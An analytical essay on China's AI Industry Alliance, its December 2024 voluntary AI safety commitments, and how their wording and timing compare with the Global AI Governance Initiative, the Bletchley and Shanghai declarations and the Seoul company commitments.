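# China's AI Industry Alliance in China's international AI governance diplomacy

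## The alliance and the bodies that conduct China's AI diplomacy

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is a consortium of companies, universities and state bodies that promotes the Chinese AI industry. In December 2024 it published its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, six voluntary promises on matters such as risk management, model testing and transparency. The first 17 signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, the start-up Zhipu and the state-owned carrier China Mobile. Within weeks, Singer (2025) described the commitments as possible groundwork for an international consensus in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. AIIA's safety work could also be read as part of China's foreign policy on AI, as a domestic industry programme that diplomats find useful, or as both.

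Three diplomatic texts form the background. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping put forward in October 2023, sets out China's principles for governing AI internationally. In the non-binding Bletchley Declaration, from a British summit in November 2023, China and other governments promised to cooperate more closely on the risks of AI, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The Shanghai Declaration on global AI governance came out of the July 2024 World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai.

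### Founders and members

Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, name four state bodies that set up the alliance: the National Development and Reform Commission, which is China's economic planning agency, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet. The foreign ministry is not among them. The founders wanted to carry out two industrial plans, chiefly the national AI development plan of July 2017. A deputy director of the planning commission spoke at the alliance's inauguration on 13 October 2017. More than 240 companies and institutes had joined by then, according to Cheng (2017), in *China calls for AI alliance*.

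Luong and Arnold examined the alliance's membership list from March 2020 and found 567 named members, including 511 companies, 31 academic institutions and 21 government entities. The list included 27 subsidiaries of foreign companies. Government members and state-owned enterprises made up nearly half of the 28 vice-chairs, but only 19 percent of ordinary board members and 9 percent of the lowest tier. Luong and Arnold infer from the make-up of the leadership that the alliance's activities probably follow central government priorities where these differ from what the industry wants, though they grant that state-owned firms do not obey every order. The membership count is also old. By February 2026 the alliance had 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), a notice from a European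 project that follows Chinese standardisation.

AIIA also ties its members to the state financially, through competitions whose winners can receive subsidies and state investment. In 2018 a small company, iDeepWise, won the alliance's medical AI contest, along with a 500,000 yuan prize, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and a 20 million yuan investment from a state-backed fund. Luong and Arnold think such sums are small in general but could be decisive for a young firm. A company of that size has good reason to stay on good terms with the alliance, and presumably to sign what it is asked to sign, but the prize money is unlikely to persuade Tencent or Huawei to do so.

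### The think tank that runs the alliance

According to Singer, MIIT guides AIIA. It does so largely through the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the ministry that serves as the alliance's secretariat. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes, reports that CAICT's experts contribute to policy and legislation and often publish articles setting out the ministry's view of current issues. The survey treats CAICT and AIIA together because they carry out many of their projects jointly.

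The two also share leaders. Yu Xiaohui is president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA, and CAICT listed both titles in July 2025 when it announced a revised version of the commitments, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). (CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of Chinese institutions that deals with foreign counterparts.) Wang Jiangping, who chairs AIIA's strategic committee, is a former vice minister of MIIT. Wei Kai presented the alliance's annual report in February 2026 as head of its general group, and two months later he spoke at the next plenary as secretary-general of MIIT's AI standards committee, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026). With so many people in common, the alliance is unlikely to take a position that differs from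 CAICT's.

AIIA founded its Safety and Security Governance Committee in September 2023 under Shi Lin, a director at CAICT. The name includes both words because the Chinese *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". The committee and CAICT built a test for large models, the AI Safety Benchmark, with 400,000 questions in Chinese across text, images and video. Some questions test for what the benchmark's developers call anti-human inclinations, and others for politically sensitive content. In the first round, in early 2024, CAICT tested eight models and published anonymized scores. Several experts interviewed for the survey said that companies take part in CAICT's evaluations largely because a good score helps them sell to customers.

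This work appears to serve the domestic industry, but it also draws on foreign ideas. In March 2024 CAICT and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, began collecting examples of good practice in managing the risks of the most advanced models. The topics included an equivalent of Western laboratories' policies of tying precautions to their models' capabilities. The people who run AIIA's safety work therefore knew about the foreign debate well before December 2024 and didn't need diplomats to tell them to borrow from it.

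### Who speaks for China abroad

The foreign ministry manages China's relations with other governments and its missions to the UN, but it shares responsibility for AI diplomacy. The most sensitive matters go to President Xi, who agreed with President Biden that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. At the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke for China and presented Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative to the plenary, according to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University (I-AIIG, 2026). Chen's ministry is one of AIIA's four founders, but he spoke as a member of the government.

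CnAISDA is a network whose main function is to represent China in international conversations. Its members include CAICT, and one of its leading figures is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the network's exact relationship to the government as unclear, although its leaders credibly claim official support. Singer and colleagues see CnAISDA as a sign that Beijing will now discuss the risks of advanced AI outside the UN as well, although Chinese governments have traditionally preferred the UN for such talks.

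AIIA has no known mandate of this kind. Its own foreign ties are mostly with industry, such as the memorandum on AI in telecommunications that it signed in Shanghai in June 2025 with GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators (GSMA, 2025). Where UN agencies are involved, CAICT tends to be the partner. At WAIC in July 2025, CAICT issued a safety initiative for open-source models with the UN Industrial Development Organization and the British Standards Institution (City News Service, *Open source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business*, 2025). In practice, AIIA and CAICT are not always clearly separated. *What we do to embrace the Intelligence new norm*, a presentation by a CAICT employee, Wang, has the names of both bodies on its title page. The International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency, hosts the presentation on its website.

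One speech suggests that AIIA may have a diplomatic role. Gan Xiaobin, a deputy director-general at MIIT, told the alliance's plenary in February 2026 that deeper engagement in the UN, in the BRICS group of emerging economies and in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, was one of four strategic priorities. He also named stronger industry self-regulation. But these were the ministry's priorities, and he asked the alliance to help build a globally competitive industry. Yu's aims for AIIA that year included supporting Chinese companies' overseas expansion and broadening international partnerships, which is closer to trade promotion than to diplomacy. The foreign ministry could still have issued an unpublished instruction, since much coordination between Chinese agencies is not public. If diplomatic aims do reach the alliance, they most likely come through CAICT, whose staff work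 on both alliance business and diplomacy.

### The self-discipline pledges of 2019 and 2020

In 2019, before the December 2024 commitments, AIIA worked on two other voluntary pledges, which are easy to confuse because their names are nearly the same.

AIIA's general pledge, the Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline, was released as a draft for public comment on 31 May 2019. New America's *Translation* (2019) of the pledge has 18 articles, and its introduction describes AIIA as apparently "pseudo-official". Signatories would keep AI systems "secure/safe and controllable", with humans able to take over promptly, and would protect privacy and accept supervision by society. They would also strengthen cross-border exchange on AI governance and help to write international standards. AIIA was therefore drafting promises about international cooperation more than four years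 before Xi put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative, so a similar promise in a later AIIA text is weak evidence that diplomats were involved in writing it.

The second pledge was narrower and had a regulator's backing. Sheehan (2024) recounts in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that in early 2019 the CAC charged AIIA with setting up a committee on AI and online content. CAICT led the committee, with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as partners, and its head was Shi Lin, who now runs the safety committee. The committee drafted a pledge on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts or news items a user sees. Under it, companies would protect user data, respect the user's right to choose and "spread a positive and healthy online culture". The committee also wrote technical requirements for these algorithms, which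 by 2020 had become a certification for news apps. It asked companies to submit descriptions of software for creating or detecting deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or sound made with AI, and started work on ways to evaluate detection tools.

Binding rules followed, starting with a regulation on recommendation algorithms, which the CAC published in draft in August 2021 and which took effect in March 2022. A regulation on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other AI-generated content, took effect in January 2023. MIIT co-signed both. The first clearly resembles the committee's pledge because it requires providers to "actively transmit positive energy" and lets users switch recommendations off.

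Singer and Sheehan differ on how much credit the alliance deserves for this. Singer holds that the AIIA groups' recommendations formed the foundation of the two regulations. Sheehan makes the weaker claim that the committee gave the CAC a chance to learn about the technologies and try out possible rules, and gave outsiders a preview of where regulation was going. His chronology supports the weaker claim, because it shows that the CAC knew what it disliked before the committee first met. State media had been attacking recommendation algorithms since late 2016. In September 2017 the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, carried an article calling on companies to practise self-discipline and on the government to improve its rules. In April 2018 the CAC had the news app Toutiao pulled from app stores for three weeks.

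As far as Sheehan could trace, several later additions to the rules had nothing to do with the committee. The protections for delivery workers go back to a September 2020 magazine exposé. The ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices probably came from the antitrust authority, and the term "deep synthesis" came from Tencent's research institute, which wanted a less ominous term than "deepfake". So the pledge anticipated little of the regulation beyond the part the CAC had cared about from the start.

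On this evidence, an AIIA pledge is a fair guide to what a Chinese regulator already wants from companies at home. Singer suggests that the backing for the December 2024 commitments could likewise foreshadow future policy, but he is reasoning from one precedent, and the circumstances differ. The CAC, which commissioned the 2019 pledge, could turn it into law and had visibly begun to do so. For the 2024 commitments, Singer points only to MIIT's implicit backing and names no regulator that commissioned them. The 2019 pledge was also purely domestic. The CAC wanted to control what Chinese users saw on their phones, and foreign governments were not the audience.

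## How the 2024 commitments compare in wording with the diplomatic texts

If diplomats were involved in the December 2024 commitments, the wording might reflect it. AIIA's drafters could have borrowed from the principles China promotes abroad, the declaration it signed at Bletchley, or the promises that companies, most of them foreign, made at the Seoul summit seven months earlier.

### The three diplomatic texts

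China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), describes AI's dangers only in general terms, as "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". The ministry wants a testing system "based on AI risk levels" and asks developers to keep AI under human control at all times. Much of the rest concerns relations between states. The ministry says that countries supplying AI to others should respect their sovereignty and obey their laws, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs. It objects to "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI and to the disruption of the supply chain by "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase Chinese officials often use for American export controls. It also favours open-source technology, wants developing countries to get more help and a bigger say, and supports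 talks at the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, is more specific about danger. It focuses on "frontier" AI, meaning mainly general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The signatories see a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which could come from deliberate misuse or from losing control of a model that doesn't do what people intend. They are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They give developers of frontier models a particularly strong responsibility for safety testing and list human oversight among the matters that need attention. The declaration doesn't use the word "sovereignty", but it lets countries take different approaches "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks",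 which leaves China free to regulate as it likes. The signatories also promise to help developing countries build up their AI capacity. They mention the UN only for its Sustainable Development Goals.

The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) is much closer to the Initiative than to Bletchley. *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai, 2024) describes its purpose as extending and implementing the Initiative's principles, and it copies some of the Initiative's wording. Both texts contain the phrase "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", list nearly the same terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal groups to guard against, and promise every country equal rights, opportunities and rules. The declaration makes the UN the "main channel" for governing AI, and its section on safety gives special weight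 to data security and privacy. It keeps human decision-making and supervision as the basis for managing risk and doesn't mention catastrophic harm.

The Shanghai text encourages "more timely and agile self-discipline norms for the industry", and AIIA published a set of such norms less than six months later. But the alliance had been drafting self-discipline pledges since 2019, so the wording may describe what Chinese industry bodies were already doing.

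### The six commitments beside Seoul

The closest foreign counterpart to AIIA's text is a company pledge, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks. Each company sets thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them and gives examples. It takes advice from its home government where appropriate. If a company can't bring the risk below the threshold, it must not develop or deploy the model.

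Under Commitment I of the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) text, each company appoints a leader for AI safety and a team to assess risks throughout a system's life. Signatories of the Seoul commitments likewise agreed to assign roles and resources, but they also agreed to set thresholds, whereas AIIA's signatories "define realistic safety risk baselines". "Realistic" is probably a translation of 符合实际需求 ("fitting actual needs"), the wording in CnAISDA's bilingual July 2025 version. A company can apparently choose a baseline to suit its own business, and it does not promise to hold back a model that fails to meet it. Commitment I also covers safety measures for open-source releases, which the Seoul commitments do not mention. These measures matter a great deal for Chinese developers, many of whom publish their models for anyone to download.

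In Commitment II, companies promise to "red-team" their models before each release or update, meaning that experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. When testing large models, they will prioritize general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Chinese companies hope to sell AI in these sectors, and the commitment's stated aims include better performance as well as safety. In Seoul, companies promised that both outsiders and their own staff would red-team models for "severe and novel threats". AIIA's signatories don't promise outside testing, and their commitment doesn't mention the cyber and biological dangers that worried the governments at Bletchley.

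Commitments III and IV are the most technical and have the least in common with the Seoul text. To protect data, companies will check training data for "poisoning" (harmful material planted by an attacker), encrypt operational data and restrict access to it, and stop models from revealing business secrets or private information. To protect infrastructure, they will monitor hardware and software, run simulated break-ins and prepare procedures for incidents. The Seoul text has only short promises in this area, such as protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The Shanghai Declaration's emphasis on data security is a closer match, though any company that handles customers' data has commercial reasons to make the same promises.

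Commitment V, on transparency, is the AIIA commitment closest in wording to the Seoul commitments. AIIA signatories will inform the public about a model's "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations", while Seoul signatories will report capabilities, limitations and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The Seoul signatories also undertake to give details they can't publish to trusted bodies, including their home governments, whereas the AIIA text refers only to "all stakeholders".

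In Commitment VI the companies promise to research frontier risks, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. The phrase "uncontrollable elements" is the only hint in the six commitments that people might lose control of AI. The companies also promise to publish their findings and build systems that help with society's most pressing problems, much as the Seoul signatories promised to help with "the world's greatest challenges".

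| | Global AI Governance Initiative | Bletchley Declaration | Shanghai Declaration | Seoul Commitments | AIIA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or catastrophic risk | Only "unpredictable risks" | Yes, "catastrophic" harm | No | Yes, "severe risks" | No, but "uncontrollable elements" |
| Risk thresholds | Risk levels only | Risk categories, optional | Risk levels only | Yes | "Realistic" baselines |
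| Promise not to deploy | No | No | No | Yes, in extreme cases | No |
| Testing before release | Testing, no timing given | Testing, no timing given | Testing, no timing given | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency | Explainable, traceable AI | From frontier developers | Traceable AI | To the public and governments | To the public and "stakeholders" |
| Open source | In favour | No | No | No | Safety measures for releases |
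| Data security | Yes | Brief mention | Yes, with emphasis | Mainly model weights | Yes, a full commitment |
| UN and developing countries | Both | Both, UN only for its goals | Both | Neither | Neither |

The six commitments don't mention sovereignty, the UN or developing countries, the subjects that China's diplomats press hardest. A text written mainly for diplomatic use would probably have included at least one of them. However, companies have little reason to discuss sovereignty, and the Seoul commitments also omit these subjects. Still, the July 2025 revision includes a commitment on international cooperation and unequal access to AI, so a company pledge can cover such subjects.

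### Shared phrases and missing citations

The diplomatic language in AIIA's text is mostly in the preamble. The English version repeats the foreign ministry's 2023 phrase "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" word for word, and also uses "people-centered" and "AI for good". Phrases that Xi introduces tend to spread through official Chinese prose, and CAICT's staff would probably use them whether or not they had diplomacy in mind. For example, CAICT's *人工智能发展报告* (2024), a report on the development of AI, begins in almost the same way as the commitments, with a wave of AI that is sweeping the globe and profoundly influencing human civilisation, and then turns to scaling laws, computing platforms and software tools.

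The English version of the commitments may draw more on the wording of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs than the Chinese version does. In July 2025 the Chinese preamble had only 风险挑战, "risks and challenges", without the word for "complicated" that appears in the Chinese original of the ministry's Initiative, *全球人工智能治理倡议*. If the Chinese preamble of December 2024 had the same wording, the translator probably knew the ministry's English version of the Initiative.

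The English and Chinese versions of another sentence in the preamble differ on whose trust the companies want to earn. In the English of December 2024, the companies recognise that self-discipline is "key to earning the trust of the global community". CnAISDA's English of July 2025 has "the international community". The Chinese sentence beside it has only 社会信任, the trust of society, which a Chinese reader would normally take to mean the public at home. The English doesn't always translate 社会 as a global or international community, since in Commitment VI it is "society".

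AIIA released the December 2024 pledge in Chinese and English, according to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language. Issuing a domestic pledge in English itself suggests an interest in foreign opinion. The Chinese preamble probably already contained 社会信任 ("social trust"), since the English differs so little between the two versions, but this is inferred from the later text. If so, someone adapted the English for foreign readers from the start, though not necessarily a diplomat. CAICT regularly deals with foreign organisations, and one of its staff could have made the change.

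AIIA's text doesn't name any of the diplomatic documents, whereas other Chinese bodies cited the Initiative in the same months. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) that it had drawn up the framework "to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative". According to SESEC, Gao Lin, a CAC bureau director, had proposed at a TC260 event in November 2023 that the Initiative should guide the development of standards. MIIT is not known to have made a similar request to AIIA.

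CAICT, which is AIIA's secretariat, cited the Initiative in the first paragraph of *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on managing AI risks that came out in the same month as the commitments. The report also quotes the Bletchley Declaration on loss of control and describes how companies in Seoul agreed to set thresholds and to halt development and deployment when the risk is too great. The commitments mention none of these texts, although the secretariat knew them all.

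The commitments don't name the Initiative, but this is weak evidence against a diplomatic link, because short pledges rarely cite other texts. The Shanghai Declaration takes whole phrases from the Initiative without naming it, and the Seoul Commitments don't name Bletchley.

### What *anquan* covers

Translators render *anquan* sometimes as "safety" and sometimes as "security", so a change from one English word to the other is no sign of a change in policy. The foreign ministry's translators mostly chose "security" for the Initiative, as in "equal emphasis on development and security". The Initiative calls for AI to be "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable", while the English of the Shanghai Declaration has "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness", apparently for the same four Chinese terms. AIIA's English title has "Safety" alone and the July 2025 title has "Security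 and Safety", but both translate the same word, *anquan*.

*Anquan* also covers a wide range of dangers. Under this heading, TC260 lists threats to "ideological security", foreign export restrictions on chips, help for non-experts who want to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and the possibility that AI may one day try to seize control from humans. CAICT's risk report has a similar mixture, with political security among the risks to the state and society, and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks to all humanity.

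AIIA's commitments don't define *anquan* or list the harms that a company must test for. A company could test for politically forbidden answers, bioweapons advice or wrong medical diagnoses, and in each case claim to have kept Commitment II.

### Singer and Colville on convergence

Singer finds the AIIA and Seoul texts strongly similar, with language that is "sometimes identical", and concludes that Seoul directly inspired the Chinese commitments. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025), which he co-wrote, says the commitments "closely mirror" Seoul's. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) is more reserved, finding similarities on transparency and basic safety research but noting that Seoul puts more weight on thresholds for critical risks.

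Singer is right that the topics and form match, since both texts list voluntary promises by AI companies on red-teaming, transparency and research, but he overstates how close the wording is. The two English texts share no phrase as long as the one that AIIA's preamble shares with the Initiative. He also writes that both sets of companies promise red-teaming to identify severe threats, but AIIA's text does not state that purpose.

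His claim about inspiration has better support outside the text. CAICT described the Seoul thresholds in a report, and the organisers of the Seoul pledge had approached Chinese companies before the summit. According to Concordia AI, when CAICT later asked AIIA's signatories for details of their safety work, it referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which are both capability-based safety policies. Foreign influence is very likely, but Seoul may not have been the only source. CAICT's report also covers the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from American companies, including a promise of strict safety tests before release, and AIIA's drafters could have taken Commitment II from those.

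Singer also lists the differences, chiefly the missing red lines. He suggests that red lines would have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI after its crackdown on technology companies. In its risk report, CAICT does advise companies to delay or cancel deployment when a high-priority risk has serious effects and they can't reduce it soon, although it treats this as a matter of weighing costs and benefits. The companies did not promise this in public. Perhaps they refused, or perhaps CAICT wanted a text that 17 companies would sign without much argument.

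Colville doubts that China and the West mean the same thing by safety. His main evidence is a set of state standards that the CAC released in March 2025, after more than a year of preparation. For red-teaming, developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. One set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed AIIA's commitments had input into the standards, so Colville thinks the standards probably reflect what the companies meant by safety and security in their pledge.

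When the China Media Project asked chatbots for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's efforts to preserve minority cultures. Alibaba's model suggested some, but also recommended government-sponsored initiatives.

This shows that *anquan* includes political control for the companies that signed, and that at least ten of them helped write the rules, but not that AIIA's pledge was about political control. The standards come from the CAC and are part of a compulsory process in which companies file their models with the state. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* likens that process to a licensing regime and counts 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. Developers had to run political tests whether or not they signed AIIA's pledge, so their chatbots would presumably have given the same answers without it. Colville himself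 accepts that some of the 31 risks match international standards.

Judging by the texts, Chinese companies have adopted several of the procedures that foreign companies use, but have not promised to look for the same dangers. The wording does not show why AIIA adopted these procedures. The commitments might read the same whether MIIT had told AIIA to imitate the Seoul text to impress foreign governments or CAICT's staff had read that text and found it useful.

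## What the order of events from October 2023 to February 2025 shows

AIIA published its commitments seven months after the AI Seoul Summit and seven weeks before the AI Action Summit in Paris. They could be a late response to Seoul or an early contribution to Paris. But Chinese ministries and standards bodies were also working on AI safety that autumn for their own reasons, and AIIA may simply have been following their lead.

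### The dates

According to Concordia AI, the 17 companies endorsed the commitments on 24 December 2024. CAICT says it researched and drafted the text and released it through AIIA in December 2024, but does not give the day. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, dates the text to 1 December. This looks like a placeholder, because AGORA also dates the TC260 framework to the first of its month, 1 September 2024. The intervals below are therefore measured from 24 December.

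| Date | Event | Distance from AIIA's release |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Xi puts forward the Global AI Governance Initiative | 14 months before |
| November 2023 | China signs the Bletchley Declaration | Over 13 months before |
| 21 May 2024 | 16 companies, one of them Chinese, sign the Seoul Commitments | 7 months before |
| 4 July 2024 | Shanghai's party secretary announces the Shanghai Declaration | Over 5 months before |
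| 15–18 July 2024 | The Communist Party's Third Plenum calls for oversight of AI safety | 5 months before |
| September 2024 | TC260 publishes its AI Safety Governance Framework | 3 months before |
| December 2024 | MIIT sets up an AI standards committee | Same month |
| 7 February 2025 | MiniMax and 01.AI appear on the Seoul list | 6 weeks after |
| 10–11 February 2025 | China signs the Paris summit's final statement | 7 weeks after |

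### China at the summits

Britain's decision to invite China to Bletchley was controversial, but Singer and colleagues report that the organisers thought it was critical that China attend. China sent a vice minister and signed the declaration alongside the US, the UK, the EU and 25 other countries.

China was less visible in Seoul. The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a joint declaration on 21 May 2024, but China was not among them, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Its absence is weak evidence about Chinese policy, since at least 18 of the 29 Bletchley signatories are also missing from the list. Beijing had not withdrawn from such talks. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, confirmed that the Chinese government would take part in the second day's meetings, according to the Financial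 Times' *big ai companies sign safety pledge* (2024). Chinese and American officials also held the first meeting of their own AI dialogue that month.

When the UK government (2024) announced the companies' pledge, it emphasised that signatories came from China and the Middle East as well as the US. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory, although the organisers had approached others. The others' reasons for not signing are not known, but a general ban from Beijing seems unlikely. Concordia AI noted that Zhipu's chief executive drew attention to the company's signature at a large AI conference in Beijing in June 2024. He would probably not have done so if the authorities disapproved.

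The Shanghai Declaration came six weeks after the Seoul summit. Chen Jining, the city's party secretary, announced it at the opening of WAIC, where Premier Li Qiang also spoke, according to Concordia AI (2024). China also held a ministerial roundtable with more than 30 countries at the conference. The following day, Concordia AI hosted a forum there on the safety of advanced models. Wei Kai of CAICT presented the AI Safety Benchmark in the same session as the director of the Frontier Model Forum, a body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. A Shanghai official cited both the Initiative and the Bletchley Declaration in one speech, apparently without treating them as rivals.

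China raised the rank of its delegation for the Paris summit, sending Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, a member of the party's Politburo, as Xi's special representative. China was one of more than 60 signatories of the final statement, while the US and the UK declined to sign. The statement was mainly about promoting AI, with safety as a condition for benefiting from it, and the summit produced no concrete safety protocols. The text was easy for China to sign, but its signing still marked a change from 15 months earlier, when the British had argued over whether to invite China to their own summit.

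### Chinese names on the Seoul list

Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul Commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025) reported that day that the British government had added them to the list, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic AI. The update log of the UK and Republic of Korea governments gives the same date, although Singer and colleagues place the two Chinese signatures on the sidelines of the summit.

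All three Chinese companies on the Seoul list are among AIIA's first 17 signatories. They are hard to spot because AIIA used registered names. MiniMax appears as Shanghai Xiyu, and 01.AI as Beijing Zero One Everything. The other 14, including DeepSeek and Huawei, have signed only the domestic commitments. CAICT counted 20 signatories of the Seoul Commitments in September 2025, the original 16 plus the four from February, so the 14 had apparently still not joined.

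All three companies that signed both are start-ups. Alibaba and Tencent have invested in Zhipu and MiniMax but have not signed the Seoul Commitments themselves. A start-up looking for customers and investors abroad probably has more to gain from appearing on a British list than China Mobile does, and that may fully explain why only start-ups signed both.

### Seoul, Paris or the domestic calendar

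If AIIA was responding to the Seoul commitments, its text should come after May 2024, cover similar ground and attract companies that had not signed in Seoul. The text did all three, and 16 of its 17 signatories were not on the Seoul list at the time. Seven months is also plausibly long enough to draft a text and get that many companies to agree to it.

However, almost any Chinese company pledge on AI safety from the second half of 2024 would have met these expectations. CAICT had also begun collecting good practice two months before Seoul, and that work might have led to a pledge anyway. CAICT doesn't link AIIA's commitments to the Seoul Commitments. Its January 2026 report presents them as two examples of industry self-discipline and describes AIIA's first, although Seoul's came earlier.

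It is also plausible that the pledge was preparation for the Paris summit. Anyone who followed the Seoul Commitments knew the summit was coming, because signatories were due to share their safety work before it. According to Singer and colleagues, several Chinese groups seemed to be bidding in the second half of 2024 to become China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. That contest ended when CnAISDA launched in Paris with CAICT as a founding member. A pledge from 17 leading companies would have strengthened CAICT's bid, though there is no direct evidence that CAICT had this in mind.

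CAICT then asked the signatories for details of their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, a month after the Paris summit. If it had wanted something to show there, it would presumably have set an earlier deadline.

Chinese leaders also had two good opportunities to mention the pledge abroad. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke about AI safety at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January, four weeks after the pledge's release, and Zhang spoke in Paris. Concordia AI's summaries of the two speeches include Ding's comparison of safety to a car's brakes and Zhang's reference to the Initiative, but no company commitments. The proposal that CnAISDA circulated in Paris cites intergovernmental summits and agreements among scientists as signs of progress, but it also omits AIIA's text.

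The release date, 24 December 2024, is also odd for a text aimed at foreigners. European and American officials and journalists are about to go on holiday on Christmas Eve. In China it was an ordinary Tuesday near the end of the year, when official bodies like to finish work. An organiser who wanted foreign press coverage could have waited two weeks and still released the text well before the Paris summit.

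Domestic events explain the December timing better. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the party's Central Committee that sets domestic goals about once every five years, called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of ...". A party study guide added that safety must not be sacrificed for development. In September TC260 published its framework and CAICT published a report on the safety of large models. In December MIIT set up its AI standards committee, with a working group on safety and governance, and CAICT published three more reports on AI. AIIA's commitments would have been a natural part of this year-end output.

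Later dates fit the same pattern. MIIT's committee published a draft plan for safety standards on 27 March 2025, 12 days after CAICT's deadline for the companies. That was too soon for the companies' answers to have changed the draft much, but the ministry and its think tank were evidently working on the same subject at the same time.

This explanation has two problems. The plenum asked for state oversight, and a voluntary pledge is at best a first step towards that. The domestic and diplomatic timelines also overlap. TC260's framework cites the Initiative, and the official commentary on the plenum's decision lists "the norms of international relations" among the things AI could put at risk. In late 2024, an official at MIIT or CAICT could please the leadership by serving the plenum's goals or the Initiative's, and a safety pledge served both.

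The pledge was most likely modelled on the Seoul commitments, and its release was most likely timed to the domestic calendar. The approaching Paris summit may have added some urgency, but the release makes sense without it. CAICT gives no reason for the timing, so this remains an inference from dates. The most useful missing evidence is the first letter in which CAICT or AIIA asked a company to sign. If it went out before 21 May 2024, the pledge did not begin as a response to Seoul. If it went out in November and mentioned Paris, the domestic explanation would be much weaker. Minutes of AIIA's safety committee, or a statement from an MIIT official about the timing, would also help.

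### Singer's claim that China's own version comes first

Singer sees the commitments as part of a wider pattern. He argues that China often launches a domestic project, in the party's language, before aligning with an international effort, because an idea needs Chinese roots to stay legitimate at home. His example is the Initiative, which China launched two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

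He has the order right, but the Initiative was a foreign-policy text rather than a domestic project, and two weeks is too short to win over doubters at home. It did give the Chinese delegates a text of their own to quote at Bletchley.

AIIA's commitments fit the pattern only partly. The Seoul Commitments had already existed for seven months when AIIA's appeared, and Zhipu signed the international pledge before the domestic one. MiniMax and 01.AI followed the order Singer describes, signing the domestic pledge first and the international one about six weeks later. Singer's article, published on 28 January 2025, ten days before the two companies' names appeared on the international list, suggested that the domestic pledge could lead more Chinese companies to sign the international one.

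But 14 of the 17 companies that signed the domestic safety pledge had not signed the Seoul commitments by September 2025. If the pledge was meant to encourage them to do so, it had not worked. It may instead have given them a reason not to sign, since they could now point to a less demanding pledge.

Starting the timeline earlier, with the draft pledge on self-discipline that New America translated in 2019, would support the claim only weakly. That pledge came five years before the Seoul Commitments and has little to do with the severe risks they address. If a gap of five years counts, almost any foreign initiative has a Chinese forerunner.

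At the UN the order was reversed, so Beijing evidently doesn't always need a Chinese version of an initiative before it joins a foreign one. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" in the General Assembly. It introduced its own resolution in July, on helping other countries build AI capacity, and the US co-sponsored it.

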